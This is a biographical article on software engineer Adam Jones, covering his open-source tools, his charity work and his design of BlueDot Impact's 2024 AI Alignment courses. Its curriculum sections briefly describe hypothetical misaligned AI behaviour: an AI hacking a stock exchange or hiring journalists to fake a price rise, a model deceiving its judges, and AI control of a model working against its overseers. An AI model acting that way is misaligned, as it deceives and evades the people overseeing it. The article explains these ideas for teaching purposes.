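# The career of Adam Jones, software engineer and AI safety course designer

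## Software projects and the path to BlueDot Impact

Adam Jones is a software engineer who led the AI Safety Fundamentals courses at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses on AI safety and other global risks. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Jones's best documented work at BlueDot was a course on AI alignment, a central part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to try to do what their developers intend. He now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

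Jones publishes code under the handle domdomegg. The earliest dated project in the record is *hideytthumbnails-extension*, a small browser extension he put on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2019. By 2024 he was leading BlueDot Impact's AI Alignment course and writing about it on its blog. He had moved to Anthropic by July 2025, when BlueDot cited his career as an example for applicants in a job advert, *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*. Jones says on his website that he now works on infrastructure for reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding outputs or actions that score well. He also mentions advising the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI safety policy, but doesn't say when.

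Adam Jones is a common name, so his handle helps identify him. The Chrome Web Store entry for his extension, *Hide YouTube Thumbnails*, lists his name and handle together. He is most likely to be confused with Andy Jones, another Anthropic engineer, who built much of the company's early RL infrastructure and lives in Washington, DC.

### Open-source software

Jones's most downloaded tool is the AWS Email Simulator. Websites often send emails, such as sign-up confirmations, through a commercial service like Amazon's Simple Email Service. Testing a site against the real service requires an Amazon account, credentials and an internet connection. The simulator runs on the developer's own machine and answers requests in the same format as Amazon's servers. The developer points the site at a local address, enters any text as credentials, and reads the captured messages in a browser, according to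 *aws-ses-v2-local*, the tool's page on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code.

Jones reported over 210,000 downloads in April 2024 and over 1 million in February 2026. The rise is plausible, since the registry recorded 23,347 downloads a week in August 2025, and at that rate the extra 790,000 would take about eight months. But the registry counts every installation, including repeat installations by automated systems each time a team tests its code, so the number of developers is far lower than the number of downloads.

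The Serverless offline watcher has a similar audience. Serverless is a framework for applications that run as small functions on a cloud provider's machines, and developers use an add-on to imitate that cloud on their own computers. According to domdomegg's *Serverless Offline Watcher*, the watcher runs any command the developer chooses whenever a file changes. It can also trigger another add-on, for example to clear out old copies of the code. Jones reports more than 450,000 downloads.

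The thumbnail hider, which removes or blurs YouTube's often clickbait preview pictures, has a wider audience. Jones reports that teachers use it in class to keep distracting or unsuitable images off the screen, and that others use it to avoid spoilers. The Chrome store listed 60,000 users in March 2025, which supports his own figure of more than 50,000 a week. The Firefox version, published by domdomegg as *Hide YouTube Thumbnails*, had 1,908 users in December 2025.

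Jones made an unofficial electronic version of the postal vote application form for Great Britain. Voters used to print the form, sign it and send it to the right electoral registration office. In Jones's version, documented on GitHub's *postal-vote* page, the voter answers some eligibility questions on a website, enters their details and signs on the screen. The server puts these into a PDF, finds the registration office from the postcode and emails it the form. A hidden check for bots stops anybody from using the service to flood councils with mail. A voter who fails the check gets the completed PDF and has to send it themselves.

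Jones calls this the "first proper electronic version" of the form, and the claim turns on the word "proper". Inkleby's *Fixing Postal Vote Application* (2016) is another developer's account of a website, built in a day, that filled in the same form and looked up the council's address but left the voter to print, sign and post it. That developer had built an on-screen signature too, and switched it off. He took the law to require a handwritten signature, and feared that some of the 376 registration offices would refuse anything else. Jones read the law differently. He cites regulations of 2001 under which an electronic signature satisfies the requirement to sign, and adds that every council he had dealt with was happy to accept one. (The regulations he cites are for England and Wales, while the service also covers Scotland.)

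The government also began accepting postal vote applications online. In June 2022 people could still apply only on paper, as reviewers at the Central Digital & Data Office noted in *Apply for a postal vote & Apply for a proxy vote* (2022), though an online form was coming. On 13 November 2026, 1,712 people applied online and 674 on paper, according to the government's *Apply for a postal vote Performance dashboard*. Jones's documentation gives no launch date, so it is unclear whether his version came before the official one, or by how long.

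A last group of tools deals with Airtable, an online service halfway between a spreadsheet and a database. Staff can edit an Airtable table without programming, so a colleague can change a column and leave an application that relies on it running with wrong or missing data. With Jones's library, documented on Pkg Stats' *airtable-ts* page, the developer declares in advance what kind of data each column holds. The library compares the declaration with the live table and stops with a clear error when the two disagree. It can also track columns by permanent identifiers, so that renaming a column doesn't break the application. A separate companion tool, domdomegg's *airtable-ts-codegen*, writes the declarations automatically and has only 124 downloads a week.

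The library is used in several live applications, according to its documentation, which does not identify their owners. They are plausibly BlueDot's, since its staff published a post in July 2024 about keeping Airtable in sync with Bubble, a tool for building web applications without code.

In December 2024, *airtable-mcp-server* (domdomegg, 2024) connected Airtable to AI. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools and data, which Anthropic had launched the month before. It lets a language model inspect a database's structure and search, add, change or delete records. Other programmers had made 23 forks (copies of the code to build on) by April 2025, and Jones reported more than 125 in February 2026. The server may well predate his move to Anthropic, but this can't be confirmed without a date for the move.

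### Raise

Jones also does unpaid technical work for Raise, a charity that encourages students to think about effective giving. It began at Cambridge as May Week Alternative. Students donated the price of a ticket to a May Ball, one of the university's lavish summer parties, and in the first year they raised £12,700 for the Against Malaria Foundation with matched funding, according to Trinity College Cambridge. The format remains similar, with students donating a sum that is significant to them, matched funding doubling it, and the year ending with their own party, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Raise/MWA 2026* page. May Week Alternative's *MWA Yearbook* lists a six-year total of £466,495 from 2,697 students.

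Volunteers run all of Raise, with student chapters at universities and a small national team supporting them. Raise's *The Team* page lists Jones under "Technology & governance". He is a trustee, maintains the website and the open-source donations platform, and handles relations with the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales.

Because donors can pay in instalments, the Raise platform keeps three kinds of record: a fundraiser, usually one chapter's campaign in one year; the donations within it; and the payments that make up each donation, such as a student's third weekly £9. For testing, the developers use *Serverless Offline SES V 2*, an add-on domdomegg published to run the email simulator inside the Serverless framework. The postal vote service uses the same add-on, so at least some of Jones's developer tools are in regular use in his other projects.

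In 2024 Jones published a short list of things he would like to exist, much of it based on the needs of volunteer-run charities. It included a cheap password manager for teams and a to-do list that would remind Raise's treasurer to prepare the annual accounts and alert the trustees if the treasurer did not respond. At BlueDot he automated similar chores.

### Gaps before BlueDot

There is little public record of how Jones came to AI safety, and none of his education, any earlier employer or the date he joined BlueDot Impact. BlueDot's *Blog posts* lists him as the author of "Our 2023 internal cybersecurity course", published in July 2024. That title is the closest evidence of a start date. It suggests he was on the staff in 2023, but he could have joined later and written about the course then.

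Jones also hasn't explained why he turned to the field. On his site, he describes what worries him about AI now, but not how he came to worry about it. No reliable source states that he studied in Cambridge or met AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with money and careers. Both would be easy to infer, because Raise and BlueDot began in Cambridge and the organisers of BlueDot's early alignment course worked for an effective altruism group there.

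### BlueDot Impact and its courses

BlueDot's origins are better recorded, mostly by one of its founders, Jamie Bernardi. He took a physics degree at Cambridge and spent two years as a machine learning engineer at Audio Analytic, a start-up whose software recognised sounds such as breaking glass. He then left to research safer AI independently. Bernardi (2023) recalls in *Jamie Bernardi* that it had taken him four years to reach the front of the field, and that newcomers badly needed a quicker way in. One of his future co-founders had already sketched an AI safety course and was looking for someone to run it.

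Bernardi began running AI Safety Fundamentals courses in 2021. He planned to continue his research alongside them, but demand grew too fast. He and two others founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact trained 900 people in 2023, when it moved to London, 3,500 in 2024, and over 10,000 in total by 2026, when it moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

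Bernardi later moved into AI policy. He held a 2024 winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and then another fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS's profile, *Jamie Bernardi*, lists running the course as a past role. Jones led the alignment course in 2024. There is no record of whether he took it over directly from Bernardi, but the two wrote a post together for BlueDot's blog that July.

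The courses are free and online. BlueDot sorts participants into cohorts, small groups that meet each week for a discussion led by a facilitator. During the learning phase, participants do the week's readings and exercises on the course hub, BlueDot's web platform, then discuss them at the meeting. In the project phase, which takes up the last weeks, each participant completes their own project.

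### The follow-up of the 2022 alignment course

BlueDot's main evidence that such a course changes careers comes from a group that Bernardi and a colleague, Dewi Erwan, taught in 2022, using a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The organisers received 450 applications and made 342 offers. In BlueDot's history, this is its first AI safety course and has 400 participants; in Erwan's follow-up, published in May 2024, it is the second round. Nothing links Jones to it, so its results are a baseline for the courses he led but don't measure their effect.

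BlueDot started with the 342 people who had received an offer, whether or not they finished the course. Applicants had supplied a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience and career plans, and from these BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, staff checked their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent them a survey in January 2024. They counted 123 of the 342 working on AI safety about full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although it is 36%.

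That leaves 105 newcomers to the field. When they applied, 85 of them already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have sped up their move. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 went on to do, read their survey answers, and credited the course with the change. In the main text of the follow-up, BlueDot attributes the moves of "most of the 20" to the course, but in the conclusion it attributes all 20.

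The evaluation lacked a comparison group, since BlueDot did not look at what happened to the applicants it rejected or to similar people who never applied. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the course and the survey, and Bernardi has written that he had expected AI safety to stay a niche field well into the 2020s. Some people with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 would surely have entered the field without a course. The staff were also evaluating their own course, partly from online profiles, and did not report how many graduates answered the survey.

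The cost per career change depends heavily on how many changes are attributed to the course. The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or about £7,500 each if only the 20 are counted. If the course caused only half of those 20 to change direction, the figure rises to £15,000. Even that might be good value for a career in a small field, but the follow-up cannot establish which figure is right.

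By 2024 the course had changed a lot. In 2022, participants worked from a fixed list of readings and a few open-ended discussion prompts, and the organisers mostly did not know who did the reading or who turned up.

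## The AI Alignment course of March 2024

Jones led the course from 3 March 2024, and its facilitators had a timed plan for every meeting. Participants spent two to three hours a week on readings and exercises, then met on Zoom for an hour and fifty minutes. Jones writes about the curriculum largely as his own work, but a colleague, Li-Lian Ang, worked on the course with him, and no author is listed on the session plans.

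BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* lists sessions 0 to 11. Session 0 was an icebreaker. According to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates*, participants also had to teach themselves the basics of machine learning that week from readings and exercises, with no discussion. Session 1 looked at how AI might change the world in the coming years, and session 2 introduced AI safety and alignment.

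Session 3 covered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF is much of the reason chatbots behave fairly well. But people can't reliably judge work that is too long or difficult for them, such as a summary of a whole book. Session 4 therefore covered scalable oversight, which is a set of techniques for helping people judge such work. One technique is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Even a model that gets good marks might be deceiving its judges, so session 5 covered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model reasons by studying its internal workings.

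Session 6 covered technical approaches to governing AI, and session 7 covered ways to contribute to the field. In sessions 8 to 11, participants tested, developed and published their own projects.

### From reading to group activity

Session 2 shows how the parts fitted together. By the end, participants were meant to be able to explain from memory what an AI system was supposed to do, what it did instead, and whether this was "outer" or "inner" misalignment.

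*What is AI alignment?*, a BlueDot Impact reading, explains these two terms. Jones published it on 1 March 2024, two days before the course began. It starts with a person who has a true goal, X, such as making their company valuable. The AI system needs something more definite to train on, so the person gives it a proxy, X′, such as raising the share price. In training, the system may learn a third goal, X″, such as getting newspapers to report that the price has risen.

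Outer misalignment is a mismatch between X and X′, as when the AI hacks the stock exchange and the share price goes up, but the company is worth no more than before. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between X′ and X″, as when the AI hires journalists to report a price rise that never happened.

One could say that the journalist example shows outer misalignment, because in the article's version the developers rewarded the wrong thing, the appearance of favourable stories. The article's maze example is clearer. An AI earns a reward for solving mazes, and in training the exit is always at the bottom right. The reward is correct, but the AI learns to head for that corner, and gets stuck there when a new maze has its exit elsewhere.

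Jones warns in his article that some failures are hard to classify. A participant on a later run of the course described this difficulty in the blog post *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*. The cohort could make a case for both labels on a seemingly simple example, and the participant sensibly concluded that recognising and managing a failure mattered more than naming its type, although the session plan had a somewhat different aim.

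Before the meeting, each participant researched one case of misalignment as an exercise. The meeting began with 15 minutes on questions from the readings. Participants then voted on six statements, for example that good AIs will protect people from bad ones, and talked in pairs about the beliefs behind their different votes. After a short break, they turned to the cases they had researched.

Jones calls the format of this last activity "teach-swap-explain". Participants paired up with someone who had studied a different case. One partner taught their case to the other for seven minutes without looking at their notes, and then they swapped roles for another seven. Back in the full group, the facilitator picked two to four people to explain the case they had just been taught, and their partners said whether the summary was accurate. The group then discussed it. This took 21 minutes.

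People presented their partner's case rather than their own, so they had to ask questions until they understood it. Their partner was there to correct any misunderstanding when they presented. The ban on notes relies on the testing effect, the finding that recalling something fixes it in memory better than rereading it. Session 4 used the same format for scalable oversight techniques.

In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that participants often named these activities among their favourites and said that having to teach someone made them do the exercise. The activities depend on both members of a pair, however, and Jones reports some complaints about partners who had not prepared properly.

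In session 1, participants had to decide how to respond to a scenario in which a secretive company would release a human-level AI in 24 hours. Partway through, the facilitator announced that North Korea had stolen the model. Some participants doubted that the scenario was realistic, so Jones changed parts of it and gave facilitators more help with questions. In session 3, participants tried to make real chatbots show known faults of RLHF, such as echoing a user's opinions or inventing facts. Staff had tested the ten listed faults on ChatGPT 3.5 beforehand and reproduced eight of them.

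### Readings written for the course

Jones found surprisingly little reading to assign. He writes in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) that the team thought there was no excellent introduction to scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability or technical AI governance. Research papers covered all three, but they assumed readers already knew the field. The team therefore wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight, which participants said they valued as a quick way into a crowded subject.

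Researchers use the word "alignment" in many ways, so *What is AI alignment?* gives the course's own definition early on and lists ten others from researchers and companies at the end. Without a shared definition, a cohort would struggle to discuss whether something is misaligned. Jones also wrote *Why are people building AI systems?*. In *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), the blogging participant called it a "sucker-punch" after a gentle start to the week.

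Jones tried using language models to help with the course, but they suggested readings that did not exist and often explained technical concepts incorrectly. They were more useful for drafting comprehension questions, the optional quizzes that let participants check their understanding of a reading. About half the questions they drafted were vague or irrelevant, about 30% were wrong, and about 20% were good. This was still useful because he could generate far more questions than he needed and discard most of them. These rates reflect one course designer's experience with the models of early 2024 and do not show how current models would perform.

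### Lead cohorts

Each week, a lead cohort went through the session before the others. The first one met on 27 February, five days before the official start. Jones watched recordings of these sessions, read the comments in the cohorts' documents and corrected the plan for everyone else. According to the template, facilitators should wait until just before they meet to copy the activities, because the plan might still change.

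In a lead cohort, members agreed too much for the voting exercise to prompt a lively discussion, so the team tried different statements during the week. The recordings also suggested that small cohorts wanted more time as a full group and large ones wanted more time in pairs, so Jones told facilitators to adjust the timings to suit.

Running a lead cohort is an easy way to find an activity that overruns or a question that prompts little discussion. It doesn't show that the corrected version taught people more, because Jones kept no cohorts on the old plan for comparison. Members of a lead cohort also got the roughest version of every session.

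### Attendance, ratings and projects

The core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. The least popular readings, including an article on the chip maker Nvidia, still averaged 3.7. Very low ratings were rare, and came about equally from people who found a reading too easy and those who found it too hard. Jones concluded that he did not need to split the course by technical skill.

Attendance and projects can be compared with earlier courses:

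| Course | Attended last learning session | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment, March 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 25% |
| AI Alignment, March 2024 | 74% | 36% |

The 44% for the 2023 alignment course is Jones's best estimate, because BlueDot kept poor records of that course, so the size of the large apparent improvement is uncertain. The March figure is 12 percentage points higher than that of the pandemics course, which has reliable attendance data but covered a different subject. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024), Jones gives the March figure as 71% instead of 74%, which makes little difference.

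Some of the gain may have come from a change in who was counted rather than from better teaching. For the first time, applicants had to submit the hours they were free to confirm their place. Anyone who had lost interest could drop out before the course began, and would not be included in the attendance figures.

Attendance then fell from 74% at session 7 to 54% at session 8, when projects began, and to 39% at the last project session. One likely cause is that BlueDot reshuffled the cohorts at that point, a decision it soon reversed. But Jones points out that attendance is a particularly poor measure in this phase, because some participants met their facilitator one-to-one instead and others skipped meetings to work on their projects.

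None of these figures measures learning, and BlueDot did not test participants before and after the course. Attendance shows that people found the sessions worth their time, or at least felt obliged to their cohort. Ratings show what readers liked, but they overrepresent people who kept reading, because someone who drops out in week 3 never rates the week 5 readings.

Projects are better evidence of what the course achieved, since participants had to produce something. BlueDot rated 42% of submitted projects as high-quality, meaning they were clearly written, original, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. But a good project may owe more to its author than to the course. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that PhD students, who already do research, submitted high-quality projects far more often (27%) than any other group. Postdocs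 and professors had the lowest rate, at 6%, which Jones could not firmly explain.

Participants' answers to the weekly exercises would have been the best evidence of learning, but the course hub lost many of them. Some disappeared when participants pressed submit, and others were only partly saved. BlueDot began advising participants to keep a copy elsewhere. Many stopped trusting the hub and stopped sharing their answers, so Jones could no longer see how they were coping with the exercises. Technical problems with the hub were the most common complaint in the end-of-course survey, at 16% of responses. Jones attributed many of these problems to outside suppliers, which BlueDot was already trying to replace.

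### Scoring applications

BlueDot received over a thousand applications for the course. Staff previously scored applications by hand against several criteria, usually from 1 to 5, before making a decision. This was slow, and different people gave the same applicant different scores, according to *ai-evaluator-extension*, BlueDot Impact's documentation for the tool that took over the scoring. The tool runs inside Airtable and passes each application to a language model along with the criteria. Staff then read the applications and made every decision themselves, which still took several days.

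In a pilot, the model scored applicants as accurately as people did when the criteria were clear enough. BlueDot disclosed the practice in its privacy policy and let applicants ask for a human to redo the scoring. Most accepted applicants Jones interviewed were surprised to hear that people were involved at all. He worried that the model might be biased against unusual candidates and added criteria to flag them for a closer look, but acknowledged that nobody had rigorously checked whether this worked.

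Matching human scorers is only useful if the human process picks the right people. Jones compared participants whose applications were ranked "strong yes", based on both scores and staff judgement, with the other accepted participants. Facilitators identified 11% of the "strong yes" group as especially promising, against 5% of the others (p = 0.04). In the "strong yes" group, 14% submitted a high-quality project, against 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one session, against 30%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

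One modest result out of three is weak support for the rankings. They may be somewhat better than they look, because Jones could only compare people BlueDot had accepted, which left out the weakest applicants. But when he looked up a few applicants he had rejected, he thought he should probably have accepted them. He suspected that the strongest applicants were often too busy to do a project, or were already doing similar work in their jobs.

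### Scheduling and changes of cohort

After applicants had entered their free hours, another program grouped them into cohorts by availability and experience, and BlueDot sent calendar invitations. Of those with a confirmed place, 93% attended their icebreaker.

Participants who couldn't make a session could switch to another cohort, either for that week or permanently. BlueDot received 1,052 such requests. The course hub handled 85% of them automatically, which left about 158 for staff. These were the difficult cases, usually from people who couldn't make any of the sessions on offer. Staff had to decide before the next meeting whether to overfill a cohort or put a beginner among experts.

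There were more requests for manual changes than there should have been, because the automatic system broke at one point and often loaded too slowly to show the available sessions. Later in the course, Jones required people to give a reason for each request, and the number of requests fell. He accepted that some people would probably skip the session instead.

BlueDot estimated in May 2024 that the logistics of a course took about 0.2 of a full-time job. In 2022 they had taken one person three months of full-time work, plus two weeks for two people to evaluate applications. The saving must be large, but 0.2 looks too low for everything the staff did in March and probably leaves out much of the support work. Over three months it comes to about 13 working days. In addition to the 158 changes of cohort, the team received about 300 requests by email and 250 on Slack, its chat platform. Even if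 some of these overlapped, the staff would have had around ten minutes for each and no time for anything else.

A new program automatically removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row, so that cohorts would not fill up with absent members. Because of a bug, it also emailed some participants who should have stayed on the course to say they were off it. Jones realised this fairly late. He doesn't say how many people were affected, but staff spent a lot of time dealing with the confused replies. Absences did not clearly fall. Jones still thought the idea was sound and that a version without the bug would cause little trouble.

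### Rapid grants

In late April, as the project phase approached, BlueDot began offering participants small grants for expenses such as rented computing power, which AI projects often need and students may not be able to afford. The grants also covered software, access to paywalled papers and moderate travel costs, but not the participant's time or a new laptop, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*.

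BlueDot approved 93% of applications, and the median award was £200. It promised to try to reply within two working days, and took 7.2 hours on average to decide. It could decide quickly because it paid only against receipts and applicants had already spent weeks on the course. Jones expected the whole scheme to cost about £2,250, including £250 of staff time.

Two of the prize-winning projects had grants. Most recipients told BlueDot that without the money they would have done a much more limited project or none, though people applying for a grant have a reason to say so. A more persuasive case is a participant who never applied. This person had assumed that running some AI models would cost thousands of pounds, but the scheme prompted them to work out the cost, which was about £10.

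The grant scheme continued after the course ended. BlueDot later reported in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that it had made 77 grants, worth over $50,000 in total, within a few months. Decisions have become slower and now take five days on average, according to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*.

### Working in public

Much of this is on record because Jones argued that BlueDot should publish its internal work. BlueDot Impact's *Working in public*, which he wrote in June 2024, announces a trial of the idea. By then BlueDot had released its session plans, its guidance and training for facilitators, and all of its own software, including the scheduling and scoring tools. Jones thought that even a small obstacle, such as having to email for a document, would put off newcomers who did not yet feel part of the field. He also expected fewer questions and hoped the material would make BlueDot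 look like a good place to work.

The retrospectives on the March course came out in July under the same policy. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI alignment March 2024 retro*, BlueDot wrote them mainly for its own staff, but also with applicants, recruits and funders in mind, so the praise in them calls for some caution. The failures are easier to believe, since an organisation seeking funding has little to gain from admitting that it removed people from a course by mistake.

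*I made an AI safety fellowship* describes how an organiser adapted BlueDot's facilitation materials into slides for a student group, covering almost the same topics as sessions 1 to 7. Several former participants had also asked for the scheduling tools, but Jones admitted that these still needed work before others could easily run them.

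## Changes to the course after March 2024

The next AI Alignment course ran from June to October 2024. Participants had praised the March course, so the team kept most of it and changed the parts that had caused trouble.

The team first removed the introductory week on machine learning, which people had confused with that week's icebreaker meeting. BlueDot Impact said at the time that the team had moved the essential content into session 1 and made some of the other readings optional. Every week then followed the same pattern of readings, exercises and a discussion.

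The team then added a session on robustness, unlearning and control. Robustness research is meant to make models hold up against people who deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Both were active areas of research that the March course had left out. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers. The March course had covered it in the governance session, where it was a little out of place. The new session brought the learning phase up to eight sessions, the usual length of a BlueDot course.

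For the project phase in March, BlueDot had put people with similar projects into new cohorts, hoping they would help each other. Instead, the change confused participants and put them among strangers, and staff had to find new meeting times and deal with complaints. In June, BlueDot meant to keep everyone in the same cohort throughout, but this only partly worked. As attendance fell, some cohorts became too small and BlueDot had to disband them, once with little warning to the cohort and its facilitator. Jones thought this was probably a mistake.

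Participants' most common question about projects was whether they could see good examples. Before the March course, BlueDot had none to show for alignment, because it had run projects on only one earlier alignment course, in 2023. Few of those projects were excellent, and many were closer to career planning than research. The June participants could look at the March projects. Staff had also noticed that most March projects needed clearer writing, so they provided templates for the proposal and final write-up, and asked participants to set weekly goals and comment on each other's work.

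### Better results, uncertain causes

Half of the June participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March, and BlueDot rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality, up from 42%. The share of all participants who submitted a high-quality project therefore rose from about 15% (0.36 × 0.42) to 28% (0.50 × 0.56).

Attendance at the last learning session of the June course was 67%, compared with 71% in March (or 74%, according to Jones's earlier review). The June course had an extra week before that session, so a small fall isn't surprising. Far fewer people dropped out during the projects than in March.

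It is hard to know how much of this the changes explain, because BlueDot made them all at once, again without a comparison group. Jones was unsure why project attendance had improved. The participants may also have been different. BlueDot chose not to advertise the June course to university students, because undergraduates had attended less and submitted weaker projects, according to BlueDot Impact's comparison of advertising platforms. With fewer undergraduates, both project figures could have risen even if the course had stayed the same.

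Another problem with the quality ratings is that the judges changed. Until June, BlueDot relied on staff, facilitators and contacts to judge projects. It then hired judges through a public advert and screened them with a short test, in which they marked a project and wrote feedback. Jones reports no check that the new judges were as strict as the old ones. Participants also saw the marking criteria earlier and more prominently than before, so they had a better idea of what the judges wanted.

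The rise in submissions doesn't depend on the judges. If the high-quality share had stayed at 42%, the extra submissions alone would have raised the combined figure from 15% to 21%. The rest of the increase, from 21% to 28%, is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of judges applied the same standards.

Jones's own impression of the projects was less favourable than the ratings. He thought the writing was better than in March, "but not by a lot", and that most participants' research taste, the ability to tell a good research idea from a bad one, had gone from poor to okay. Some participants and a facilitator complained that 20 hours was too short for a substantial project, and that several of BlueDot's suggested projects would take a beginner longer. Others wanted more help with programming.

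He was happier with what people had learned. Most of the participants he interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques, and their projects and exercise answers also suggested that they had learned the material. But people who agree to an interview or finish a project are likely to be more committed than other participants.

### The test of project feedback

In June, BlueDot tested the effect of staff feedback on project proposals, one part of the project phase. Commenting on proposals takes a lot of time, and staff could review only about half of them. They chose that half at random, so 41 proposals got staff feedback and 40 did not. All participants still got comments from their cohort and facilitator.

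Staff wrote notes in the planning documents and suggested ways to narrow each project or make it more original or useful. Judges later marked the finished projects from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Jones published these results in October 2024 on BlueDot Impact's blog:

| | With staff feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| High-quality project | 49% | 60% |
| Communication score | 3.5 | 3.2 |
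| Relevance score | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality score | 2.9 | 3.2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The high-quality figures appear to be shares of all proposals (20 of 41 and 24 of 40) rather than of submitted projects. Jones concluded that BlueDot should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. He suggested that participants were already getting enough comments from their cohorts, that beginners struggle more with carrying out an idea than with choosing one, or that early criticism had discouraged participants. He had not tested any of these explanations.

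This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between March and June, because the feedback was assigned at random. But the groups were small, so the results are still consistent with a benefit of up to about ten percentage points in the share of high-quality projects, or with considerable harm. A large benefit is unlikely, and with staff time so short, that was a good enough reason to stop or rethink the feedback.

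### Finding applicants

Jones thought the paid advertising for the March course had been poor. For the June course, BlueDot tried advertising on five platforms, mainly to software and machine learning professionals. Two of the platforms were small: Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, and DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers.

| Platform | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted applicant |
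|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | None accepted |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | None accepted |
| DEV Community | £9.73 | No applications | None accepted |

A click on Twitter cost about an eighth as much as one on LinkedIn, but an application cost more, because BlueDot needed nearly 700 Twitter clicks for each application, against about 45 on LinkedIn. LinkedIn was still expensive, with each accepted applicant costing about half of what BlueDot had spent per student on the whole 2022 course.

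The figures are less exact than they look. The platforms' tracking was unreliable, so BlueDot combined data from its links with applicants' answers about where they had heard of the course, then used judgement to divide the credit. If someone clicked a LinkedIn advert but had first heard about the course from a friend, BlueDot might credit LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant.

Jones also reports that LinkedIn applicants were slightly better, with a higher acceptance rate than those from other sources. But the costs in the table imply that BlueDot accepted about 33% of applicants from LinkedIn and 40% from Twitter. Jones may have meant the other sources combined, or the numbers from Twitter may have been too small to matter. People already working in AI safety also told him they had seen the adverts on Twitter and Reddit. He took this as a sign that BlueDot was reaching the right kind of person,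 but admitted that these were arguably the wrong people, since they didn't need a course to get into the field.

### What the course taught and left out

Jones's main criticism of the June course was that it explained catastrophic risk poorly. Some facilitators had told him the course might not be clear enough about its focus on catastrophic and existential risks. He agreed, and blamed session 2, which introduced alignment. It was the only session whose readings had an average rating of 4 out of 5 or lower, and he thought its learning objectives were unclear. Participants often did not understand how serious the risks could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. This was a serious fault in a course meant to move people into the field. Jones planned larger changes to session 2 for October.

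One facilitator had a deeper objection, that the techniques in the course did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. Jones records this without replying. The objection seems more justified for RLHF than for scalable oversight, which at least tries to deal with work that people can't judge unaided. Nobody knows how far scalable oversight will succeed.

Agent foundations research takes on such problems more directly. It uses mathematics, philosophy and theoretical computer science to study how powerful AI agents might behave, whatever technology they run on. Jones included it in a list of topics the course didn't cover, which he published on 12 December 2024, a date recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered*.

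The list, on BlueDot Impact's blog, also includes developmental interpretability and shard theory. Unlike mechanistic interpretability, which the course did cover, developmental interpretability studies how a model's structure changes during training. Shard theory holds that reinforcement learning leaves an AI with many separate influences, or shards, rather than a single goal. Each shard affects the AI's decisions in certain situations. Jones compares this to a hungry person who stops work for lunch because doing so has worked well before, not because they are maximising some overall objective.

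Jones's reason for leaving these topics out was that an eight-week, part-time course can't cover everything. This doesn't explain why he omitted these topics in particular, though he does note that most of the course dealt with experimental research on existing kinds of AI systems. BlueDot Impact had published an almost identical list for the June course, so the omissions were not new in October.

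Agent foundations had disappeared even earlier. It was the eighth unit in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, but BlueDot's session list for March 2024 has nothing on it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the removal in a comment on *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields*, a post of 25 March 2024 by Jamie B, evidently BlueDot's co-founder Bernardi. The reader argued that slow theoretical work matters less if powerful AI is coming soon, and that most beginners would get little from a week on agent foundations and might wonder why they had to learn it. The reader was also tempted to create a separate course on the subject for people who already knew the basics.

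This is a reasonable case for leaving agent foundations out of an introduction. The argument about timing is weaker than the one about beginners, because it depends on a forecast. Jones's own description of the field also gives some reasons to include it, since he points out that future AI may not use today's methods and that researchers still don't agree on what alignment is.

Some sessions already had too much material. Mechanistic interpretability had the highest-rated readings of any session in June, but it drew the most complaints because several participants found it very hard. Some suggested spreading it over two weeks. Participants saw AI control as the least relevant part of the new session, and Jones considered dropping it because later sessions did not build on it and there were few good readings.

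### The modular proposal

In September 2024, Jones proposed splitting up the courses. AI Alignment and AI Governance each had about four weeks of introduction, four weeks of core content and five weeks of projects, and only the core content differed much. People who took both had to repeat a lot of material, and some complained. Staff also had to maintain two versions of similar sessions. The courses' length and fixed start dates also put people off. Applicants could wait about three months to begin, and only about half of those who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advert applied.

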